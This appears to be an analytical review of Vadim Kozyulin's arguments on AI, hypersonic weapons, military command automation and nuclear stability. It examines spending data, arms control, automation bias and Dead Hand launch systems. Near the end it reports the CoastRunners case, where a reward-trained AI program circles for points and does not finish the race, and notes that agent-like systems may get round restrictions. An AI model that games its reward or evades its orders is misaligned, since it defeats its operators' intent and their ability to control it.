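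### Hypersonic and space weapons

A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, so it is hard to intercept. If it can destroy a missile silo with a conventional warhead, a government could try to disarm its enemy without using nuclear weapons. The enemy might still retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is probably what Kozyulin means when he writes that hypersonic weapons lower the threshold for nuclear conflict. He also thinks that machine learning and autonomy make it easier to use nuclear weapons for battlefield tasks, and gives the American B61-12, a precise, lower-yield bomb, as an example.

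Stefanovich agrees that conventional weapons are becoming capable of strategic tasks, but he thinks hypersonic missiles can also delay the use of nuclear weapons. Both may be right, because the side that has good conventional missiles can wait to use nuclear weapons, while the side they are aimed at may feel that it can't. PIR Center's *Nuclear Weapons* takes a view closer to Kozyulin's in its arms control chapter, warning that hypersonic missiles can make strikes on nuclear forces more effective and start an arms race.

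Hypersonic weapons are a poor example of a threat from AI because they are dangerous mainly for their speed, and would still be dangerous with much simpler software. Some of the hardware described in the 2019 chapter was also a weak guide to the future. The X-43A was a NASA research craft that last flew in 2004, and Boeing dropped the XS-1 spaceplane a few months after the chapter came out.

Kozyulin's argument about space is better. He describes a planned American network of 550 satellites and says the US Air Force is studying how to track moving targets on the ground from orbit. Such satellites might find the trucks that carry mobile nuclear missiles, which are roughly the land equivalent of missile submarines. AI would be essential because people could not examine so many images in time. Finding the trucks would threaten crisis stability, but Horowitz points out that the attacker would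 have to track all of them at once, pass on their positions and hit them before they moved. The attacker could lose several cities if it missed a few trucks.

An arms race in space doesn't depend on solving this problem. Kozyulin notes that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, such as interceptors that destroy their target by hitting it.

### Which countries are most exposed

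SIPRI expects large and varied nuclear arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, even against enemies with AI, because they have too many hidden or hardened targets to destroy at once. Smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. The paper also suggests that China is building up its arsenal partly because it fears advanced American conventional weapons.

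This supports Kozyulin's conclusion about an arms race but weakens the idea of a disarming strike on Russia. The 1990 Soviet–American formula leaves out the countries with the most to fear.

Horowitz thinks a government's willingness to take risks with AI depends mainly on how confident it is in its ability to retaliate. A confident government has little reason to take such risks, but a nervous one may accept less reliable systems because they react faster or stay on patrol longer. He admits there is hardly any evidence yet to test this. If he is right, even a weapon that doesn't work could cause harm, because a government that wrongly believes its submarines can be detected will still want more missiles.

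*The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability* (Nadibaidze and Miotto, 2023) compares how the United States and Russia discuss the subject and concludes that AI's effect is what states make of it. That goes slightly too far, since whether a drone can keep up with a submarine doesn't depend on how states see it. But it is a useful correction to Kozyulin, who tends to infer a weapon's effect on the nuclear balance directly from its range and speed.

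### Technological dictate

In 2019, Kozyulin argued that technological dictate drives governments to join a race that makes them less safe, because a state that falls behind may never catch up. He applied this idea to AI and hypersonic weapons, as well as to 5G networks, exoskeletons and cyborg insects.

Kozyulin thought that no country would win the AI arms race. He considered it very unlikely that anyone could again gain a lead like the one the United States had in 1945, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. He expected weaker states to look for unconventional and highly destructive ways to protect themselves, perhaps through cyberattacks. His view that no one would win is hard to reconcile with his warning in the same year that AI made military dominance possible. The two claims are compatible only if governments are pursuing an advantage that they could not keep for long.

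In the 2026 slides, Kozyulin calls the idea "technological predetermination" and pairs technologies with the strategies that followed them, such as tanks with armoured offensives and nuclear weapons with massive retaliation. On another slide, he describes a "mechanism" of sliding into the First World War, in which railways, the telegraph, conscription and mobilisation plans inspired Europe's general staffs.

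He doesn't explain the steps on the slide, but the argument is familiar. Conscription gave each state a huge reserve of trained men. The telegraph could call them up within hours, and trains could carry them to the border on a fixed timetable. The army that mobilised first would have an advantage, and stopping halfway would wreck the timetable, so each mobilisation in the summer of 1914 pressured the next government to mobilise too.

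This is an example of crisis instability, because the danger came from the advantage of moving first. It would better support a warning about fast weapons and short decision times than the slides' conclusion about an arms race.

Technology also left more room for choice than "predetermination" suggests. Austria-Hungary and Russia both reinforced their armies during the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, with much the same railways and telegraphs, and did not go to war. France had plenty of tanks in 1940 but used them very differently from Germany. States also sometimes resist the pressure to adopt new weapons. Horowitz notes that the United States decided against flying its new B-21 bomber without a crew on nuclear missions.

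### What the spending figures show

Kozyulin's main evidence for a new arms race is American military spending. According to his slides, the US military budget grew by 26.4% between 2010 and 2024, from $691.2 billion to $873.5 billion. Spending on military research and development grew by 129.1%, from $63.3 billion to $145.0 billion, and its share of the budget rose from 9.2% to 16.6%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the figures don't allow for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 44% over the same period, so in real terms the whole budget shrank by roughly 12%, while research still grew by about 59%. The starting figure for research also looks too low, since the Pentagon's research budget for 2010 was about $80 billion. With that figure, real growth in research falls to about 25%.

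Even so, the Pentagon did move money towards future weapons, as Kozyulin argues, though the trend is not perfectly steady. He says the 2026 request of $179 billion was $38 billion more than in 2025, which implies spending of $141 billion in 2025, slightly less than in 2024. Elsewhere in the slides he puts total US military spending in 2024 at $997 billion, apparently using a broader definition, which would make the research share 14.5%.

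These figures are a poor measure of AI spending because the research budget also pays for aircraft, missiles, satellites and years of testing. The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in its 2024 budget, a little over 1% of the research total, though other programmes contain AI work too. Kozyulin's figures for individual AI projects are unreliable. For Project Maven, which uses AI to find targets in images, he lists a $1.3 billion contract with the company Palantir on one slide and a budget of $13 billion on another.

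His comparison of national research spending is much weaker. It comes from reports that governments send to the UN, and these are some of the rows:

| Country | Year of report | National currency | Kozyulin's figure in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2015 | $75 billion | 60.45 billion |
| Russia | 2016 | 687 million roubles | 10 million |
| South Korea | 2020 | 3,872 billion won | 2.87 billion |
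| India | 2020 | 158 billion rupees | 1.6 billion |
| Turkey | 2020 | 415 million lira | 27 million |
| China | none | no separate figure for research | none |

The table's figures imply that the United States spent 6,000 times as much on military research as Russia. This can't be right, because Russia was developing several new nuclear weapons at the time. It must have paid for most of that work under other headings or left it out of the report. The figures also cover different years and use different exchange rates. At the average rate for 2020, Turkey's spending would be about €50 million, nearly twice the figure given. Given these problems and the lack of data for China, the table can't show who is ahead in an arms race, let alone in AI.

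### The missing Russian weapons

In the strategic stability section of his 2019 chapter, Kozyulin names American bombs, spaceplanes and drones, and discusses Chinese drones, but names no Russian weapons. The next chapter in Saalman's volume, by Hwang Il-soon and Kim Ji-sun, is about two Russian weapons. Poseidon is an unmanned, nuclear-powered torpedo, 24 metres long, with a nuclear warhead of up to two megatons. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a reportedly unlimited range. Hwang and Kim want to ban such weapons because their reactors could contaminate large areas for a very long time and unpredictable autonomous decisions could trigger a nuclear war.

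Poseidon is more relevant to AI and nuclear stability than most of Kozyulin's examples. It reportedly has a range of 10,000 kilometres and a speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so an attack at full range would take more than two days. That makes it almost useless for a surprise attack on missile silos, but suitable for retaliation. Horowitz says unmanned nuclear weapons might improve stability by making retaliation more reliable, though he also fears accidents when no one is on board. Poseidon might therefore help crisis stability under the 1990 definition while giving other countries a reason to build more weapons.

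Stefanovich says Russia leads the world in deploying hypersonic missiles, so it isn't simply reacting in this race either. He thinks the missiles have been more stabilising than not, which is a convenient conclusion for a Russian analyst, though he does acknowledge Russia's deployments.

Kozyulin tends to present Russia as a country that others force into the arms race. In an article for Modern Diplomacy on American "strategic invulnerability", he wrote that US weapons and strategies revived the threats that the Soviet Union had associated with Ronald Reagan. In the 2019 PIR Center paper, he contrasted Russia's military budget of about $48 billion with the nearly $90 billion that the United States spent on military research alone. That difference explains why Russia might prefer a few unusual weapons to a broad competition, but those weapons are also part of the arms race.

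### Kozyulin's remedies

Kozyulin's most practical proposals build on European arms control. Under the Vienna Document of 2011, states in Europe and Central Asia exchange data on their main weapons, announce certain exercises in advance and allow visits to airbases. In his chapter in Saalman, he suggested adding armed drones to the document's list of combat aircraft and helicopters. He also wanted to revive the approach of the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. New categories would cover armed drones, autonomous ground vehicles, and cruise and hypersonic missiles. East Asia could adopt similar rules.

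Both agreements have weakened since he wrote. Russia suspended its participation in the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and left it in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended it too. The Vienna Document still exists, but Russia has stopped supplying its annual data, and states have not agreed on a new version since 2011.

Reviving the two agreements would leave much of the nuclear problem unaddressed. The conventional forces treaty did not limit navies, so it would not cover drones that follow submarines. Neither agreement deals with cyberattacks or weapons in orbit, and American weapons based in the United States are outside the area they cover. Limits on large armed drones and missiles in Europe could still make a surprise attack harder.

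The blockchain records that Kozyulin proposed for military robots would have a more basic weakness because they couldn't show whether the information was true or complete when it was entered. Each entry contains a code calculated from the previous one, so changing an old entry leaves a visible break. But an army could leave a drone out of the records from the start, and few armies would share them during a war anyway.

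The last remedy he proposed was political leadership. In 1954 Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for an end to nuclear tests, although India had no nuclear weapons. Nine years later a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kozyulin hoped someone would similarly take up the cause of stopping technological dictate. He thought the United States was best placed to lead but unlikely to do so, and wondered whether Europe might.

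The 1963 treaty is a less encouraging precedent than it looks, because nobody can detect from a distance what software a drone is running. The treaty banned the kinds of nuclear test that the nuclear powers could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests because those powers could not agree on inspections.

Other analysts suggest smaller steps better suited to the dangers. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. It might help if a drone collided with a submarine it was following. The European Leadership Network recommends that states discuss which nuclear systems should be off limits to cyberattack. Such limits would directly address left-of-launch weapons, though it is hard to verify that a state is keeping a promise not to use a secret weapon.

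Even these steps require agreement on what to discuss. McDowell (2025), in *Stability by Any Other Name*, finds that a decade of high-level discussions did little to bring Russia and the United States closer, and they still disagree about what such talks should cover. According to Stefanovich, Russia wants arms control to include all strategic weapons, nuclear and conventional, offensive and defensive. That would cover most of the weapons on Kozyulin's list, but it would also require Washington to negotiate over missile defences it has long refused to limit.

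## Handing military command to machines

Part of Kozyulin's third threat, strategic time pressure, is already visible. Armies clearly use AI to sort intelligence, and they are starting to use it to recommend actions. There is much less evidence that they are removing people from the final decision, and the most serious report of this concerns Russia.

### How the person becomes the slow part

In his 2019 PIR Center paper, Kozyulin argues that technology will eventually require the machine to make the decision too, rather than leave a person with one button to press. The software needs time to turn its findings into something a person can understand, which makes the person a "brake" on the process.

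Suppose a headquarters receives 10,000 drone images an hour. Nobody can look at them all, so software picks out 50 possible rocket launchers. The staff can plan only ten strikes an hour, so software drafts all 50 plans and the commander spends a minute approving each one. If the enemy then learns to move its launchers within 30 seconds, the commander's one-minute approval is the longest delay left, and someone will propose removing it.

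In his chapter in Saalman, Kozyulin writes that time pressure leads armies to hand work to AI, and that handing work to AI causes time pressure. Both can be true if there are two armies, because each one speeds up to gain time for itself and so leaves the other with less.

AI can also give people more time. O'Brien (2019) describes in *Whither Skynet?* how the CIA photographed a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, at a nuclear storage site in 1962 and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts connected the pictures only in January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. Software that matched them at once would have helped President Kennedy while leaving the decisions to him. But Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation.

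Pakistan faced this pressure during its fighting with India in May 2025, when India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an airbase near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30–45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. They think this gives Pakistan a strong reason to use more AI. But AI would not change the short distance or the missile's speed, which caused most of the problem.

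### Three levels of instruction

Kozyulin distinguishes three ways of giving orders to software, which he took from a 2017 article in a US Army magazine. His own example is a patrol to secure an area. With a drone guarding a supply depot overnight, the levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | What the officer orders | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Command by directive | Fly to point A at 200 metres, film the gate for two minutes, turn left, fly to point B | Almost nothing |
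| Command by plan | Visit points A, B and C | The route between them, including how to avoid a storm or a mast |
| Command by intent | Keep the depot secure until dawn | Where to fly, what looks suspicious and what to do about it |

At the third level, the officer has to trust how the software interprets "secure". It might follow a truck for an hour and leave the gate unwatched, or treat a farmer as an intruder. Human subordinates make such mistakes too, and good armies still give them orders by intent because the person on the spot often knows more than headquarters. But a lieutenant has years of shared training and can usually guess what the commander would not want.

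Kozyulin's levels measure how much detail an order contains, not how dangerous the task is. A missile that follows exact instructions can start a war, while a mapping drone given only its commander's intent may be harmless. The scheme would be more useful if it also distinguished what the machine may do without human approval.

### The comparison with stock trading

Kozyulin expects military command to become like stock trading, where people set the priorities and programs make thousands of trades a day. In his 2026 slides, he adds that a trading program can either alert an operator, who makes the final decision, or trade by itself. He puts the average time from placing an order to its confirmation at three milliseconds, so a trader who stops to approve each order will lose to one who doesn't.

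The comparison works well for missile defence on a ship, where seconds matter and the targets are machines. It works less well for decisions to invade or to use nuclear weapons, because few of them depend on milliseconds. Banks, too, still have people decide whether to buy another company. A missile strike also can't be undone, whereas American exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after automated selling helped cause the "flash crash" of May 2010.

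### The systems he cites

Project Maven, the Pentagon's image analysis programme, is his best example of the early stages. It began in 2017 with video from small drones over Iraq. Kozyulin says that analysts had been spending 80% of their working time just looking at images. Google left in 2018 after 3,100 employees signed a protest letter, and Palantir took over. In his account, Maven has since grown from a tool for spotting objects into a platform meant to combine all the army's combat data. This growth fits his prediction that AI will move from analysis towards command, although he gives no figures on how often officers follow Maven's suggestions.

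COMPASS, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, deals with the "grey zone" between ordinary rivalry and war. One part of the software is meant to infer what an opponent wants, and another assesses the opponent's actions and weak points. The system then suggests "probing actions" to the operator and tracks how the opponent reacts. A probe that the opponent misreads could make a crisis worse. But grey-zone contests usually last months or years, so COMPASS is an odd example of time pressure.

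In 2026 Kozyulin added "agentic" AI, which he defines as systems that can set goals and plan and carry out multi-step tasks without constant human control. He says the Pentagon's 2026 strategy prioritises Agent Network, a programme that experiments with AI agents for managing battles. This is command by intent on a larger scale, and probably the strongest support for his 2019 forecast. His other example, the Replicator initiative, fits less well because its main purpose was to buy thousands of cheap drones quickly.

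His only Russian example is the National Defence Control Centre in Moscow, which he calls a giant nervous system. It connects 73 federal agencies with 1,320 state corporations and defence firms, and monitors troop movements, transport, the press and social media. Kozyulin writes that it can store 236 petabytes, compared with 12 at its Pentagon counterpart, and that it runs at 16 petaflops, compared with 5. These numbers are a poor guide to who is ahead. On another slide, he says one American agency processes nearly a petabyte of satellite images a day, enough to fill the Pentagon centre's 12 petabytes in under two weeks. Two modern AI servers can reach 16 petaflops, though at lower numerical precision. More importantly, storage and computing power don't show whether the centre's software drafts orders or only displays information.

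### Lavender and the use of AI advice

Kozyulin writes that Lavender, an Israeli program, gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. According to his slide, the army allowed the program to kill up to 15–20 civilians if at least one Hamas fighter died too. As a result, he says, 100 or more civilians died for every fighter.

He has misread the figures. They match those in an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Intelligence officers told Abraham that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions authorised more than 100 in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander. Kozyulin presented a limit for a few senior targets as the overall result. At that ratio, the roughly 70,000 deaths that Gaza's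 health ministry had counted by late 2025 would include fewer than 700 fighters, which is far too low. The army also gave the permission to officers, not to the program. Israel denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

The slide omits the part of Abraham's report that best supports Kozyulin. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If this is accurate, a person still approved every strike but exercised almost no judgment.

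Psychologists call this automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it. Su and colleagues warn that people who make nuclear decisions could mistake the software's suggestions for their own judgement. A 2024 experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn suggests who is most prone to the bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or from AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. Training might therefore help, but the participants were ordinary citizens who were not under fire.

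Kozyulin argues that automation bias is more dangerous because AI can hallucinate, producing plausible but false information, and because it explains its conclusions poorly. An officer could catch an invented missile launcher by checking the original image, but 20 seconds may not be enough time. A smooth but false explanation is worse than none, and Kozyulin complains that AI gives people whatever explanation they want to hear.

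Language models may also give bad advice even when their facts are right. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which these models contributed to escalation or nuclear use.

### The proposal for an American "Dead Hand"

In 2019 Kozyulin wrote that someone in the United States had recently raised the need for an automatic system for using nuclear weapons, similar to the Soviet Perimeter system, which people in the West call Dead Hand. He saw this as a sign that the push for faster decisions now extended even to the use of nuclear weapons.

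He almost certainly means the proposal in Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), though he doesn't name it. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons might leave a president at most six minutes to decide on a response. Under their plan, the president would choose in advance a response to each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, pick the matching response and send the order.

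This differs from Perimeter, which the Soviet leadership would switch on only if it feared losing control of its forces. The system would then look for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, and officers in a bunker would make the final decision. Perimeter could reduce time pressure, because leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait to see whether a warning is false. The American system would act on the warning itself, so a false alarm could start a war.

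In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) described the plan as giving AI control over the launch button. O'Brien, who made the most detailed objections, argued that the threat was not new, since submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. Over a long distance, Russia's Avangard hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it would give the president more time. He also thought the system would fail when it was most needed, because an enemy would feed it false data before a war and destroy its sensors once the war began. He preferred mobile command posts, sealed orders for submarine captains, or a presidential plane that can refuel in the air.

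AI handles ambiguous information much better now than in 2019, which weakens part of O'Brien's argument. But better software can't recover data from a radar that no longer exists. AI also has very few real nuclear crises to learn from, as Su and colleagues point out. One was in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, didn't believe it.

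The proposal was weaker evidence than Kozyulin made it sound. Lowther and McGiffin were two analysts who did not speak for the government. They listed AI as one of four options, called it "no panacea" and said they mainly wanted people to take the loss of time seriously. Kozyulin also treated a magazine article as a warning sign even though his own country had built an actual Dead Hand more than thirty years earlier.

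### What nuclear powers have promised

The United States has since moved the other way, at least on paper. In 2022 it promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also submitted a joint paper with Britain and France on responsible practices for nuclear powers. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both stressed human control over nuclear decisions. Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France have also endorsed a summit document that includes the same principle.

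Su and colleagues write that Russia has no clear official position on the subject. The closest thing they found is a December 2024 interview in which Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's nuclear missile forces, said that replacing a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". The word "currently" leaves room for a change of mind. Su and colleagues also cite Western studies which find that most Russian experts want to keep people in charge.

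Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, writes that one of Perimeter's developers says the modernised system can retaliate without the final human decision once someone has activated the relevant mode. Khodorkovsky is a prominent opponent of the Kremlin, and he draws on an investigation that the Dossier Center, which he founded, conducted with the Danish outlet Danwatch and *The Sunday Times*. A Belarusian state newspaper called the British report propaganda but confirmed that Perimeter exists (SB News' *Insurance against apocalypse*).

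One developer's word isn't proof, and a person may still be involved in practice even if the system can work without one. But if he is right, Russia has already built the last stage of Kozyulin's sequence, and may not have needed advanced AI, since a few sensors and a fixed rule could be enough.

States have another reason to automate a launch besides speed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, perhaps because an enemy will take a threat more seriously if nobody can call it off.

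Promises that humans will make the final decision also don't cover most of the steps in Kozyulin's sequence. A president could keep the sole right to order a launch while AI detects the attack, estimates its size and drafts the responses. The American promise goes further than most because it covers "informing" the decision, but governments have not agreed on which tasks people must keep. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the principle of human control into operational safeguards. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is already entering nuclear systems and that safety rules have not kept up. Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons object to the principle because they fear it makes a human decision to use such weapons look legitimate.

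### Is AI a tool or a decision-maker?

Kozyulin doesn't seem to have settled who is in charge once AI performs most tasks. In 2019 he expected "strong" AI, and later "super-AI", to gain the power to make decisions, including strategic ones. According to the PIR Center, he said at the April 2026 seminar that people were already carrying out AI's commands. But he also called AI "merely a tool" and said that people who fear it really fear the person behind it.

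He illustrated this last point with *Urfin Jus and His Wooden Soldiers*, a Soviet children's book in which a carpenter brings wooden soldiers to life and uses them to conquer a city. The soldiers are frightening only because they obey him.

These statements can fit together. A delivery driver takes orders from an app all day, but the company's managers chose the app and decided what it should aim for. Similarly, a soldier might follow a program's instructions while generals set its goals and can switch it off. AI would give the commands and still be a tool. Generals would hand bigger decisions to the stronger AI Kozyulin forecast in 2019, but it would still be a tool too. This is probably what he means by "indirect control", and it supports his view that people stay legally responsible.

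But it only works if the program does what the generals want, and his own argument about time pressure gives reason to doubt that it will. If they can't follow its reasoning and have no time to check its plans, they are behind the machine only in the sense that they turned it on. Yulia Tseshkovskaya, a commentator at the same seminar, added that more intelligent and agent-like systems get round restrictions more cleverly. A military system that finds loopholes in its orders is dangerous even if the people behind it mean well.

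One of Kozyulin's slides describes a program that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, crashing into other boats, because this scored more than finishing the race. Kozyulin uses the case to warn against assuming that AI will respect rules by itself, a point Tseshkovskaya also makes. The case is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the person behind the machine is worth fearing, since nobody behind this program wanted it to crash.
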